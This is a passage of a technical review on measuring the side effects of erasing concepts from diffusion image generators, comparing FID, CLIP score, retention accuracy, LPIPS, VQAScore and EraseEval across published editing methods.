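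*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* describes a larger test, Side Effect Evaluation. Its prompts combine 79 kinds of object from COCO with a size, colour and material, as in "small red wooden car". Each attribute has three choices or can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total, with four pictures per prompt. Six editing methods removed objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the test used CLIP to check whether the model could still draw everything outside the removed object and its variants. Accuracy was 92.2% for the original model, 66.9% for UCE and between 53% and 58% for the other five methods. Three question-answering models gave similar figures. The losses were largest for concepts close to the target. For example, after "blue couch" was removed, none of the edited models in the illustrated comparison could draw a blue chair.

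These losses are hard to reconcile with EraseBench. The 66.9% for UCE covers mostly unrelated concepts, whereas Amara and colleagues found little average damage from UCE even among close neighbours. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since "small red wooden car" gives a model more details to get wrong than "a car". Houses and balloons are also too few, and perhaps too easy, to show that all unrelated subjects are undamaged. In both studies, damage is greater near the target, but its usual size remains uncertain. The main results of *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* don't include FID or CLIP scores either.

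### Attributes that move to another object

When an edit removes an object, the generator can apply a word that described that object to something else in the picture. The Side Effect Evaluation test used prompts such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", where the bench was the removed object, and measured how often the picture showed a wooden bird.

According to CLIP, the original model already made this mistake in 35.0% of pictures. After the edits, the share was between 52.1% (UCE) and 61.1% (SPM), an increase of 17.13 to 26.08 percentage points. The increases were about the same size when measured with the three question-answering models. CLIP's results alone would not be convincing, because it is weak at matching attributes to objects.

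*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* illustrates a possible mechanism with maps of the generator's cross-attention. The word "wooden" mainly influenced the part of the picture with the bench before the edit, but influenced the bird once the bench was removed.

These prompts name the removed object, so they are not benign, and some developers may not mind what happens to them. The result matters more when the removed concept is a protected character or an artist's style, because a user may want the rest of the scene intact. The CLIP score would probably miss much of the problem, because a picture of a wooden bird still contains a bird and something wooden. The missing bench would lower the score, but the developer intended to remove it.

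### When FID improves and the neighbours disappear

Moon and colleagues measured both FID and the effect on neighbouring concepts in the same edited models. They chose 33 targets to remove: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten protected characters and other intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content. For each target, they took the 100 words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, that CLIP rated most similar to it. The edited model generated ten pictures for each word, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, checked whether each picture showed the named thing. They call the share that did "pinpoint-ness". They calculated FID by comparing pictures generated from 30,000 COCO captions with real photographs.

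The results for MACE are the clearest evidence that FID can miss the loss of neighbours.

| Removed | FID, original → MACE | Neighbours recognised, original → MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 13.20 → 12.98 | 48.2% → 24.1% |
| Artists' styles | 13.20 → 13.09 | 69.8% → 46.9% |
| Intellectual property | 13.20 → 12.99 | 57.8% → 38.3% |
| Unsafe content | 13.20 → 22.15 | 60.9% → 13.3% |

In the first three rows, FID improved slightly even though the model lost between a third and a half of the neighbouring concepts it could previously draw. FID showed the damage only in the last row, where the loss was much more severe.

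FID also ranks the methods poorly. Across the seven that Moon and colleagues tested, its rank correlation with the share of neighbours recognised is between 0.29 and 0.57, depending on what the edit removed. They did not report the CLIP score, but they reported ImageReward, the model that predicts human preferences, on COCO captions. Its rank correlation with the same share is between 0.86 and 0.96. Seven methods is a small sample, and Selective Amnesia raises all these correlations because it is at or near the bottom on every measure. Still, the gap resembles the one in the previous section, where the CLIP score followed the structured tests much more closely than FID did. Scores that take the prompt into account seem to reflect damage that FID misses, even when the prompts are unrelated to the neighbours. This is probably because an edit that destroys many neighbours also makes the model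 slightly worse at following prompts in general.

Even with the original model's pictures as the reference, FID doesn't show how many neighbours an edit keeps. SLD and ESD both had an FID of 4.48, but SLD kept more neighbours in all four categories. For unsafe content, SLD kept 54.1% and ESD kept 12.4%.

The neighbour test has weaknesses too. A list chosen by similarity may contain near-synonyms of the target, which ought to disappear with it. The vision-language model also makes mistakes: in trials on known pictures, it identified characters correctly 83.2% of the time and styles 82.5% of the time. Both problems lower the measured share, but the model's mistakes also lower it for the original generator, so the drop from the original generator's share is more informative than the edited generator's share alone.

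### People, stars and fresh water

An edit may remove concepts that often appear in the same pictures as the target, even if they don't resemble it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, studied three examples: people in pictures of nudity, stars in Van Gogh's best-known paintings, and fresh water in pictures of a tench, a European fish.

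The CARE score measures whether the edited model can still draw the companion. The model generates pictures from prompts that name it, such as "a misty depiction of stars". CLIP then compares each picture with the word "stars" and with 80 unrelated object labels from COCO. A picture passes if "stars" has the highest similarity of the 81, and the score is the share of pictures that pass.

Kim and colleagues also asked human raters to check whether the companion was visible. Across three companions and five models, the CARE score had a correlation of 0.905 with the share of pictures in which raters saw the companion. The method STEREO was one exception, because it produced people who were visible but so badly drawn that CLIP often failed to detect them. The correlation compares averages over many pictures, so it does not show how often CLIP and a rater agree about a single picture.

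This study, unlike most of the others, reports all three numbers for the same edited models. The original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, had an FID of 14.12 and a CLIP score of 0.3136.

| Removed | Method | FID after | CLIP score after | Companion | CARE score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | MACE | 12.70 | 0.2931 | person | 0.97 → 0.95 |
| Nudity | AdvUnlearn | 15.53 | 0.2925 | person | 0.97 → 0.36 |
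| Van Gogh | MACE | 12.60 | 0.2862 | stars | 0.89 → 0.05 |
| Van Gogh | AdvUnlearn | 14.04 | 0.3106 | stars | 0.89 → 0.76 |
| Tench | AdvUnlearn | 14.26 | 0.3093 | fresh water | 0.95 → 0.66 |

After nudity is removed, the MACE and AdvUnlearn models have practically the same CLIP score, but one still draws people and the other mostly does not. FID happens to be better for the one that still draws people. In the third row, FID improves, falling by 1.5, even though the stars almost vanish. The CLIP score falls by 8.7%, which should have worried a developer but would not have shown that stars were the problem. In the last row, both scores barely change, although the companion disappears from nearly three pictures in ten.

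The choice of CLIP as the scoring model may matter more than Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They recalculated the nudity scores with SigLIP, a similar model, and concluded that the order of the methods stayed the same, but their table doesn't support this. AdvUnlearn scores 0.36 with CLIP but 0.80 with SigLIP, the highest SigLIP score in the table and well above the original model's 0.47. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.26. Either the table contains an error or the result depends heavily on the scoring model. The human labels support the CLIP scores, but they cover only five of the models.

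The CARE score would also be of little use for the church and the temple, because COCO's labels include no buildings. CLIP would probably match an image of a temple to "church" rather than to "bicycle" or "pizza", so the score would count the temple as a church. The score can detect a missing companion, but not its replacement by something similar.

### The CLIP score, one concept at a time

Bui and colleagues used the CLIP score itself to find out which concepts an edit had damaged. For each concept they generated 200 pictures with the original model and 200 with the edited model, starting from the same random noise. They scored every picture against the name of the concept and took the average difference:

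damage to a concept = average of (original picture's CLIP score − edited picture's CLIP score)

Removing "nudity" lowered the scores for "men", "women" and "person" considerably but hardly affected "bamboo" or "garbage truck". Removing "garbage truck" damaged "boat", "car" and "bus" but left "women" almost unchanged. An average over all these concepts would have fallen moderately in both cases, without showing that the two edits had harmed different concepts.

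For nudity removal, Bui and colleagues also report FID on 30,000 COCO prompts. It ranges from 15.52 for their own method to 20.76 for the worst of the others. That comparison leaves out the unedited model, so it does not show whether the edits changed FID.

The CLIP score can therefore show much more when a developer calculates it separately for each concept, as with the church prompts earlier. In the experiment with "nudity" and "garbage truck", real edits produced differences between concepts that this method can detect.

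Even a score for a single concept is an average, so it can hide how many pictures have failed. Kim and colleagues showed this by removing nudity with STEREO several times, changing only the words that the method tried to protect, and then asking each edited model for "a person". They used an object detector to count how many pictures contained a person.

| Protected words | CLIP score for "a person" | Pictures with a person |
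|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 0.1787 | 44% |
| "person" | 0.1890 | 64% |
| A list of common English words | 0.1918 | 71% |
| "figure" | 0.1917 | 92% |

The CLIP scores of the last two models differ by at most 0.0001, yet one model leaves the person out of 29% of its pictures and the other out of 8%. Across the whole table, the scores vary by only 0.013, while the share of pictures with a person more than doubles. The average similarity doesn't show how many pictures lack the person, because a picture without one can otherwise suit the prompt, and a person who is present can be badly drawn. Counting the pictures in which a classifier recognises the concept measures these failures more directly.

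*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, a 2025 follow-up by Bui and other researchers, found that pictures of a "bell cote", the small housing for bells on a church roof, changed no matter what the edit removed. A developer who tested only one edit might conclude that its target had a special connection with church architecture. Testing several unrelated edits as well would show that "bell cote" is fragile under any of them.

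### Retention accuracy and its limits

Many researchers now report retention accuracy alongside FID and the CLIP score. UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 test collection of objects drawn in many artistic styles, divides retention accuracy into two figures. After an edit removes a style, the first figure is how often a classifier still recognises the other styles, and the second is how often it recognises the objects. After an edit removes an object, the first figure is for the other objects and the second is for the styles. In both cases, the first figure covers the concepts most like the target, and the second covers more general abilities.

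Separate figures for nearby and unrelated concepts matter because a long list of unrelated concepts can hide the damage in an average, just as a COCO batch does. After Receler removed "cat", accuracy for lynxes, tigers and panthers was 12%, 27% and 15%. If the list also included 97 unrelated concepts that stayed at 100%, the average over all 100 would fall only from 99.8% to 97.5%, while the average over the three cats would fall from 93% to 18%.

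Retention accuracy can also reveal damage well beyond close relatives when an edit removes several things at once. Bui and colleagues worked with ten ImageNet classes, including church, garbage truck, golf ball and parachute. They removed five at a time and tested the other five with 500 pictures per class. Averaged over four choices of classes, the classifier's first guess was right for 78.0% of the original model's pictures of the kept classes. This fell to 41.2% with ESD, 23.4% with UCE and 55.2% with the method that Bui and colleagues propose. They report no FID or CLIP score for these edits, so in this experiment, too, we don't know whether those scores would have shown the damage.

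Retention accuracy covers only the concepts on the list, and the developer has to compile that list before knowing what the edit has damaged. Choosing words close to the target helps, but such a list for Van Gogh might include painters and sunflowers and still omit churches. EraseBench does include "church" among the concepts to check when "Christian cross" is removed. But Amara and colleagues combine the results for "church" with those for other sensitive concepts, and with how well each method removed its targets, so readers can't tell how the edits affected images of churches.

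Developers often protect certain concepts during an edit, and these are the most likely to survive, so a test that uses them can be too easy. In ReCARE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, a program compiles a list of words to protect. The lists for nudity, Van Gogh and tench include "person", "stars" and "freshwater", the same three concepts that the CARE score tests. ReCARE's high scores of 0.94, 0.90 and 0.97 therefore show that it can preserve the concepts it protects, but they are weaker evidence about other companion concepts. A fairer test would use concepts that the method had not protected.

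Protecting more neighbouring concepts can weaken the removal. When Amara and colleagues removed "cat" and added animals such as the tiger and the panther to the protected concepts, pictures of those animals improved but still had visible flaws. As they added more protected concepts, cats began to reappear. A high retention accuracy may therefore mean that the edit removed little, so a developer has to read it together with the accuracy for the removed concept.

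The classifier's labels also limit what retention accuracy can detect. ImageNet's classes do not separate a Hindu temple from a Shinto shrine. If an edited model drew a shrine whenever a user asked for a Hindu temple, a classifier trained on ImageNet might give both the same label, and retention accuracy would not change. Bui and colleagues also use a more lenient score, which counts a picture as correct if the right class is among the classifier's first five guesses. For a picture of a temple, those guesses could easily include "church", so a model that drew a temple when asked for a church could still be scored as correct.

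A vision-language model does not depend on a fixed set of classes, because it can answer a more specific question, such as "Is this a Hindu temple?" This works only if the model can distinguish the two buildings and someone thinks to ask the question.

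## Should an edited model be judged against the prompt or against the original model?

Structured tests and retention accuracy measure whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. A developer can also compare the picture with the original model's output for the same prompt. Some pictures from edited models fail both standards. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, gave a model edited with Safe-CLIP the prompt "a chef slicing a piece of meat". The edit was aimed at violence, but the pictures no longer showed the meat or the knife. The two standards give different results when the prompt leaves a choice open, and when the original model's picture did not match the prompt.

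### What each standard protects

Even if the edited model generates a different temple from the original model's, its image can still match the prompt "a temple". Users lose little, because they never see the image the original model would have generated.

Judging an edited model by its closeness to the original can penalise an improvement. Suppose the prompt is "a church to the left of a tree" and the original model puts the church on the right. An edited model that puts it on the left has corrected a mistake, but its image is also less like the original's. Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes such mistakes so often that an edited version that stays close to it on these prompts mostly repeats its errors.

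One reason to compare an edited model with the original is that a prompt leaves much of the image unspecified. "A doctor", for instance, gives no age or sex. If a model edited to remove nudity starts drawing a temple for every "place of worship", it still passes any test based on the prompt, but a narrow edit should not have caused that change. The change is a sign that the edit affected more than intended, perhaps including subjects that nobody has tested.

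A model can also match every prompt and still lose variety, for example by drawing almost the same church each time a prompt asks for one. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) warn that some editing methods push the model towards a few safe pictures. They want the edited model to stay close to the original for each prompt separately, because an overall score such as FID can hide the loss of variety.

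### What "change nothing else" means

George and colleagues turn this aim into a formula. For any prompt, the original model draws some pictures more often than others. Among all the models that show the removed concept rarely enough, they look for the one whose probabilities differ least from the original's. The answer is

new probability of a picture = original probability × exp(−βE) ÷ Z

where E measures how strongly the picture shows the removed concept, β sets how heavily that counts, and Z rescales the probabilities for that prompt so that they add up to 1. A harmless picture has E = 0, so only the rescaling changes its probability.

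Suppose the prompt "a place of worship" produced churches 60% of the time, temples 30% and the content to be removed 10%. After an edit that removed all of that content, the model should produce 66.7% churches and 33.3% temples, keeping the two-to-one ratio. A model that produced only temples would break the rule even though every picture matched the prompt.

The rule does not fix which seed produces which picture. A seed that used to give a church may now give a temple, as long as another seed offsets the change. Comparing pictures seed by seed is therefore a stricter test than the formula requires.

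In practice, the results depend heavily on how a developer measures E. George and colleagues use CLIP similarity to the removed concept and count it only above a threshold. When they removed Pikachu without the threshold, the measure also penalised every picture with a faint resemblance to it. A vision-language model judged 49% of the pictures for unrelated prompts correct, compared with 88% when they used the threshold.

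### A model that never saw the unwanted pictures

An edited model can also be judged against a model trained from scratch without the unwanted pictures, which *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) treats as the gold standard. Such a model may differ from the original even on benign prompts. For instance, a model trained without nudes might draw clothed bodies differently, and an edited model that drew them the same way would count as undamaged by this standard.

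To compare two models, Cho and colleagues propose a distance called FADE:

FADE = average of log(reference probability ÷ edited probability) over the reference model's pictures + average of log(edited probability ÷ reference probability) over the edited model's pictures

If the reference model draws churches and temples equally often for "a place of worship", and the edited model draws 20% churches and 80% temples, FADE is about 0.42 when only the type of building counts. FADE would be 0 if the edited model also drew them equally often, even if the two models drew churches from different seeds. Calculating exact probabilities for real image generators takes too much computation, so Cho and colleagues estimate FADE from how well each model removes noise from the other's pictures.

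FADE doesn't necessarily measure utility. George and colleagues report it for eleven methods after removing artistic styles. SHS had the third-best FADE, 150, although only 30% of its pictures for unrelated prompts were judged correct. One version of ESD had a worse FADE, 254, but 84% of its pictures were correct. FADE and correctness probably disagree here because Cho and colleagues designed FADE mainly for prompts that ask for the removed concept. Training another Stable Diffusion from scratch to serve as the reference model also costs far more than the edit, so for most developers the original model is the only practical reference.

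### Comparing pictures in pairs

A paired comparison with the original model works as follows:

1. The developer chooses benign prompts and fixes a seed and the generation settings for each.
2. The original model draws one picture per prompt.
3. The edited model draws its own picture from the same prompt and the same starting noise.
4. A program measures the distance between the two pictures.
5. The developer averages the distances, preferably for each subject as well as overall.

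The original model's distance from itself is exactly zero. Each distance is also tied to a known prompt, so the developer can see which prompts' images changed most.

The usual distance is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which found that the internal features of image networks match human judgements of similarity much better than older formulas do. As *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes the calculation, both pictures pass through an image classifier, and the program compares their features at every position in several layers:

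LPIPS = sum over layers of the average over positions of |w × (a − b)|²

Here a and b are the two pictures' features at the same position, scaled to length 1. The weights w make the distance agree as well as possible with people's judgments of which of two pictures looked more like a third.

LPIPS can penalise a harmless shift in a church's position more than the church's replacement by a temple, because it compares each position only with the same position in the other picture. Suppose the church fills a quarter of the picture and LPIPS uses a single layer. If a temple takes the church's place, a quarter of the positions change. Both buildings have stone, windows and edges, so suppose each of those positions contributes 0.4, which gives an LPIPS of 0.10. If the church instead moves left, clear of its old place, half of the positions change, because church replaces sky on one side and sky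 replaces church on the other. If each contributes 0.6, LPIPS is 0.30.

Real networks soften this effect, because their deeper layers respond to larger areas. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) tested how well LPIPS agreed with people after pictures 64 pixels wide were shifted by up to five pixels. Agreement fell by less than a point when the task was to choose the more similar of two pictures, but by 7.1 or 11.5 points, depending on the version of LPIPS, when the task was to tell whether people would notice any difference. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) found that even a one-pixel shift could reverse an LPIPS judgement, and a church that changes sides moves much further than that.

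Another option is to compare the two pictures' embeddings from CLIP or from DINO, a network trained on pictures without captions. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. Each embedding summarises a whole picture, so position should matter less than it does for LPIPS. CLIP is probably more tolerant than DINO, because it learns from captions, which rarely mention which side a building is on. Even the shuffled picture of a church kept most of its CLIP similarity. DINO's training has no captions to link two different churches, so its distance may increase more when the edited model draws a church of a different design.

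DreamSim also compares embeddings, but its developers tuned them to human judgement. They wanted it to capture layout, pose and content, which fall between fine texture and general subject. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) describes it as 1 minus the cosine similarity of embeddings from several networks, which were trained on about 20,000 sets of three pictures in which people had judged which were more alike.

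The table shows what to expect from each measure, given how it works. These expectations are untested.

| Measure | A temple replaces the church on the same spot | The same church moves to the left |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | small or moderate distance | large distance |
| CLIP image similarity | clear drop | hardly any drop |
| DINO image similarity | clear drop | small drop |
| DreamSim | clear increase | moderate increase |

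### Paired distances after real edits

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) reports LPIPS alongside FID and the CLIP score for 15 editing methods, including the researchers' own, PARSE. They gave every edited model the same 5,000 COCO captions and the same seeds as the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows some of their results for removing Monet's style. The last column gives the share of direct requests for the style that still succeeded.

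| Model | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS | Style still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.23 | 31.36 | 0.00 | 76.0% |
| UCE | 14.56 | 31.22 | 0.05 | 65.0% |
| PARSE | 14.29 | 31.35 | 0.08 | 0.0% |
| HiRM | 14.40 | 31.24 | 0.14 | 0.6% |
| AdaVD | 14.40 | 31.25 | 0.24 | 5.0% |

HiRM and AdaVD have the same FID and nearly the same CLIP score, but AdaVD's pictures are much further from the original model's as measured by LPIPS. LPIPS therefore detects a difference that the other two scores miss, though it doesn't show whether AdaVD lost anything or only rearranged its pictures. UCE's pictures are closest to the original model's, but UCE also removed little of the style, so the small distance isn't evidence of a better edit.

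These figures should be treated with caution. For the methods that appear in both tables, the FIDs, CLIP scores and removal rates match those that Saha and colleagues give for Van Gogh, apart from slight differences for PARSE, so one of the tables may be mislabelled. Ten of the 15 LPIPS values are also identical to those in the results for removing nudity, and two such different edits are unlikely to have changed ten models' pictures by the same amounts.

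It is also unclear which reference images Saha and colleagues used. They describe the original model's images as the reference for both FID and KID, yet the original model itself scores 14.23 on FID and 2.41 on KID. Its FID would be zero if its images were compared with themselves. Comparing them with images generated from different seeds could give an FID above zero, because small samples bias FID upward, but KID lacks that bias and should have stayed near zero. The reference may therefore have been real photographs.

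### The SaDi index

Vice and colleagues combine safety and side effects in a single number, the Safety Disruption (SaDi) Index. With equal weights, as they use it,

SaDi = 1 − (0.5 × share of unsafe pictures + 0.5 × disruption)

Two automatic classifiers check pictures generated from a set of risky prompts, and a picture counts as unsafe if either classifier flags it. The test for disruption uses harmless phrases written by a language model, ten close to each of seven unsafe categories, such as "gut-wrenching laughter" and "burning desire". Disruption is how much closer the image generator's responses to these phrases move to its response to an empty prompt. An edit that moves the response to "violence" towards the empty-prompt response may also move the responses to harmless phrases close to it.

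| Model | Unsafe pictures | Disruption | SaDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.9% | 0 | 75.6% |
| with Safe-CLIP | 32.6% | 17.5% | 75.0% |
| with UCE | 31.3% | 13.5% | 77.6% |
| with Receler | 27.0% | 13.8% | 79.6% |
| with SLD, strong setting | 13.5% | 0 (assigned) | 93.3% |
| with the method of Vice and colleagues | 12.8% | 0 (assigned) | 93.6% |

Safe-CLIP scores slightly below the unedited model because its disruption outweighs the fall in unsafe pictures. That result depends on treating one percentage point of unsafe pictures as equal to one point of disruption, and nothing in the data supports that weighting. Vice and colleagues also measured disruption in different ways, using text embeddings for Safe-CLIP and generated pictures for UCE and Receler.

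Vice and colleagues didn't measure disruption for the two best methods. They set it to zero because neither method changes the model's weights. But Qiu and colleagues found that SLD, one of the two, does alter pictures for benign prompts. If SLD had the same disruption as Receler, its SaDi index would be about 86%, and its lead over Receler would be about half as large.

The disruption index also detects only movement toward the model's response to an empty prompt. If an edited model drew temples for church prompts, its pictures would match neither the prompt nor the original model's pictures, but the index would miss the change if they were no closer to the empty-prompt response than before.

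### Why a harmless edit can move the church

The main difficulty with paired comparison is that a small change in a model's weights can rearrange a picture without removing anything. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that a diffusion model sets the outlines of a picture in the early steps and adds details later. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so changing a single early prediction can change every later step. If an edit slightly alters the noise prediction in the second of 50 steps, the remaining 48 may produce an equally good church, but further to the left than in the original model's picture.

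Early changes don't always have this effect. Chen and colleagues adjust the early steps to avoid unsafe pictures and report that the rest of the content largely survives. But a developer can't tell from an LPIPS of 0.14 alone whether the edit removed things or moved them. To interpret it, the developer also needs to know the noise floor, which is how large the distance would be if nothing of interest had changed.

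### Finding the noise floor

The simplest reference requires only the original model. The model draws each prompt with two different seeds, and a program measures the distance between the two pictures, which are equally valid outputs. If the edited model kept all of its abilities but completely rearranged which seed produces which picture, its distance from the original should be about this large. A clearly larger distance is therefore hard to explain by rearrangement.

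LPIPS is a poor choice for this check. Two unrelated pictures of churches already differ at almost every position, so replacing one church with a temple can't raise the score much. Embedding distances and DreamSim should distinguish a temple from another church more clearly.

For a lower and usually more sensitive reference, the developer can make a harmless fine-tune of equal size. This means training a copy of the original model a little further on ordinary pictures, in the same layers that the safety edit changed, until its weights have moved just as far. One way to measure the move is

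size of the change = square root of the sum of (new weight − old weight)² over all the changed weights

The developer then compares the fine-tuned copy with the original, using the same prompts and seeds as for the edited model. The useful quantity is

excess = edited model's distance from the original − harmless copy's distance from the original

In this invented example, the distance between two pictures is 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings. The harmless copy's distance shows how much any change of that size disturbs the pictures. Any distance beyond that in the edited model is the part to attribute to the particular edit.

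| Prompts | Two seeds | Harmless fine-tune | Edited model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Kitchens | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Churches | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The edited model's distances from the original are fairly similar for street scenes (0.27) and churches (0.34), but only the church result needs explaining. Street scenes vary so much that even a harmless change produces a large distance. For churches, the edited model's images are further from the original's than images from two different seeds are from each other.

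With 100 pairs per subject and a standard deviation of 0.10 between pairs, chance alone would typically shift the excess by up to about 0.014. The results for street scenes and kitchens could easily be due to chance, but the result for churches could not. As with the CLIP score, averaging over a large mixed batch would hide the result for churches.

It would be safer to train the harmless copy on pictures drawn by the original model, because they contain little that is new to it. The *Naruto* training by He and colleagues was harmless in the ordinary sense, but it taught the model a new style, so it would set the noise floor far too high. Training several harmless copies with different random seeds would also show how much the floor varies.

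Methods such as SLD change no weights, so a fine-tune of equal size can't serve as their control. A developer could instead aim the same method at an object that none of the test prompts involve and use the result as the control. This comparison measures only the damage that depends on the target, because damage that the method does regardless of target appears in both models and cancels out of the difference.

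Cho and colleagues include a similar baseline in their tests of language models, though for FADE instead of a paired distance. Their chart marks the value that training randomness alone would produce, so readers can see whether an edited model is further from the reference than an ordinary training run might be. Saha and colleagues give no such baseline for LPIPS. Readers can use their scores to rank methods, but can't tell whether 0.14 is a large distance or about what any edit of that size would cause.

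Even a clear excess shows only that the edit changed something specific. The edit could also produce an excess by correcting a mistake, such as the original model putting churches on the wrong side of the tree. The developer has to check both models' pictures against the prompt to find out which model is right.

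## What would a better test of utility look like, and how would one know that it works?

A better test has to check far more pictures than people can look at, so recent proposals use other models to check them. Those models also make mistakes, which can look just like damage from a safety edit.

### A vision-language model as judge

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, proposed VQAScore, which turns the whole prompt into one question. For "a church on a hill", a vision-language model receives the picture and the question "Does this figure show 'a church on a hill'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes":

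VQAScore = P("Yes" | picture, question)

Unlike CLIP, the model processes the picture and the text together. Using the probability of "Yes" as the score also preserves information that a yes-or-no answer loses. If the probability is 0.95 for a church and 0.70 for a temple (invented figures), the model answers "yes" both times, but the score is 0.25 lower for the temple.

*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested VQAScore and similar measures with eleven newer vision-language models and proposed a new measure, also called DEPICT. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings on three collections of generated pictures, including one from *GenAI-Bench* (2024), which uses prompts written by professional designers. *DynEval* (2026) presents a judge trained specifically for this task.

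| Measure | Judging model | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | CLIP | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 (2024) | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |
| DynEval | Qwen3-VL-4B, trained further | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.546 |

VQAScore improved on every collection when Qwen3.5-27B replaced the 2024 model. On Winoground, the test with reordered captions, it passed 46.0% of items in full with the old model and 75.5% with the new one. People passed 85.5%, and the CLIP score passed 7.8%.

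These correlations mix different prompts, whereas a safety check compares pictures for the same prompt. *GenAI-Bench* has more direct evidence. Choosing the picture with the highest VQAScore from nine made for the same prompt significantly raised human ratings.

### Errors that judges make

Some judge models tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. Lin and colleagues found that one model, LLaVA-1.5, was biased towards "yes" on 80% of a set of questions whose right answer was "no". Such a judge would often say "yes" when asked whether a picture of a temple shows a church. Using the probability of "yes" as the score helps, because it may be lower when "yes" is wrong. It also helps to ask whether the picture shows a temple and compare the two results, as with CLIP's rival captions.

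Measures that split a prompt into yes-or-no questions often have a related flaw, because they treat "yes" as the right answer every time. For "a church without a tower", the right answer to "Is there a tower?" is no. Ramos and colleagues therefore have the judge answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone:

agreement = P(yes from picture) × P(yes from prompt) + P(no from picture) × P(no from prompt)

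Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 from the picture and 0.05 from the prompt, and gives "no" the remaining probability in each case. The agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, whereas counting only "yes" would give this correct picture 0.10. Scoring by agreement raised accuracy from 19% to 88% on a test with many negated captions, where guessing gives 25%. The gain would be smaller for a typical benign batch, because few ordinary prompts say what should be absent. The two answers can also share an error, since both come from the same model.

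Counting remains difficult. With Qwen3.5-27B, VQAScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.700 for prompts that involve attributes but 0.596 for prompts that involve counting.

A judge also needs knowledge of the subject. None of these correlations shows whether the judge can distinguish a stupa from a Hindu temple, and rare buildings are a likely weak point. *GenExam* (2025), which tests pictures that require knowledge of academic subjects, found that neither the CLIP score nor VQAScore measured whether the pictures were correct.

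A newer judge isn't always better. VQAScore's correlation on *GenAI-Bench* was 0.723 with Qwen3.6-27B but 0.659 with its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. Old judges can also become unreliable as generators change. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures that GenEval's object detector had marked as failures, and GPT-5.5 passed 190 of them. It may have passed some wrongly, and the audit didn't include pictures that GenEval had passed, but a disagreement this large casts doubt on the detector.

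Developers often report how well their judges rank whole generators. The judge in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) ranked generators on faithfulness to the prompt much as experts did, with correlations of 0.89 for Chinese prompts and 0.86 for English ones. But a judge can rank generators well and still make many errors on single pictures, because the errors partly average out. *TIT-Score* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.929 with people's ranking of generators for a measure whose accuracy was only 66.4%. A safety check on one concept compares two similar models on few pictures, so it depends more on the judge's accuracy on single pictures.

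### EraseEval

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, propose EraseEval, which combines four scores between 0 and 1:

- M1 uses prompts that name the removed concept. GPT-4o describes the original and edited models' pictures, and M1 is the similarity between the embeddings of the two descriptions. It is 0 if GPT-4o and a second model both still find the concept in the edited model's picture.
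- M2 uses prompts that only hint at the concept, such as "starry night" for Van Gogh's style. It is the similarity between the two models' pictures, and again 0 if the concept reappears.
- M3 is the edited model's CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions divided by the original model's.
- M4 does the same job with CMMD. It is 1 if CMMD has not risen and 0 if it has at least doubled.

Fuchi and Takagi chose CMMD over FID because FID depends on a network trained on ImageNet, and because CMMD is stable with fewer pictures. They cap M3 and M4 at 1, so an apparent improvement cannot make up for a loss elsewhere. They also avoid the text encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses. The total is the geometric mean:

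total = (M1 × M2 × M3 × M4)^(1/4)

If any one score is 0, the total is 0. Fuchi and Takagi tested 11 methods on 18 concepts. The table gives the averages over six objects for six of the methods.

| Method | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 0.957 | 0.659 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.877 |
| UCE | 0.835 | 0.579 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.832 |
| MACE | 0.624 | 0.473 | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.734 |
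| SPM | 0.802 | 0.286 | 0.980 | 0.811 | 0.653 |
| ESD | 0.485 | 0.302 | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.617 |
| SDD | 0.937 | 0.561 | 0.365 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Receler also had the highest total for artists' styles, LocoEdit for copyrighted content, and Forget-Me-Not (FMN) for celebrities. SDD scored 0 in all four groups because it had badly damaged the generator.

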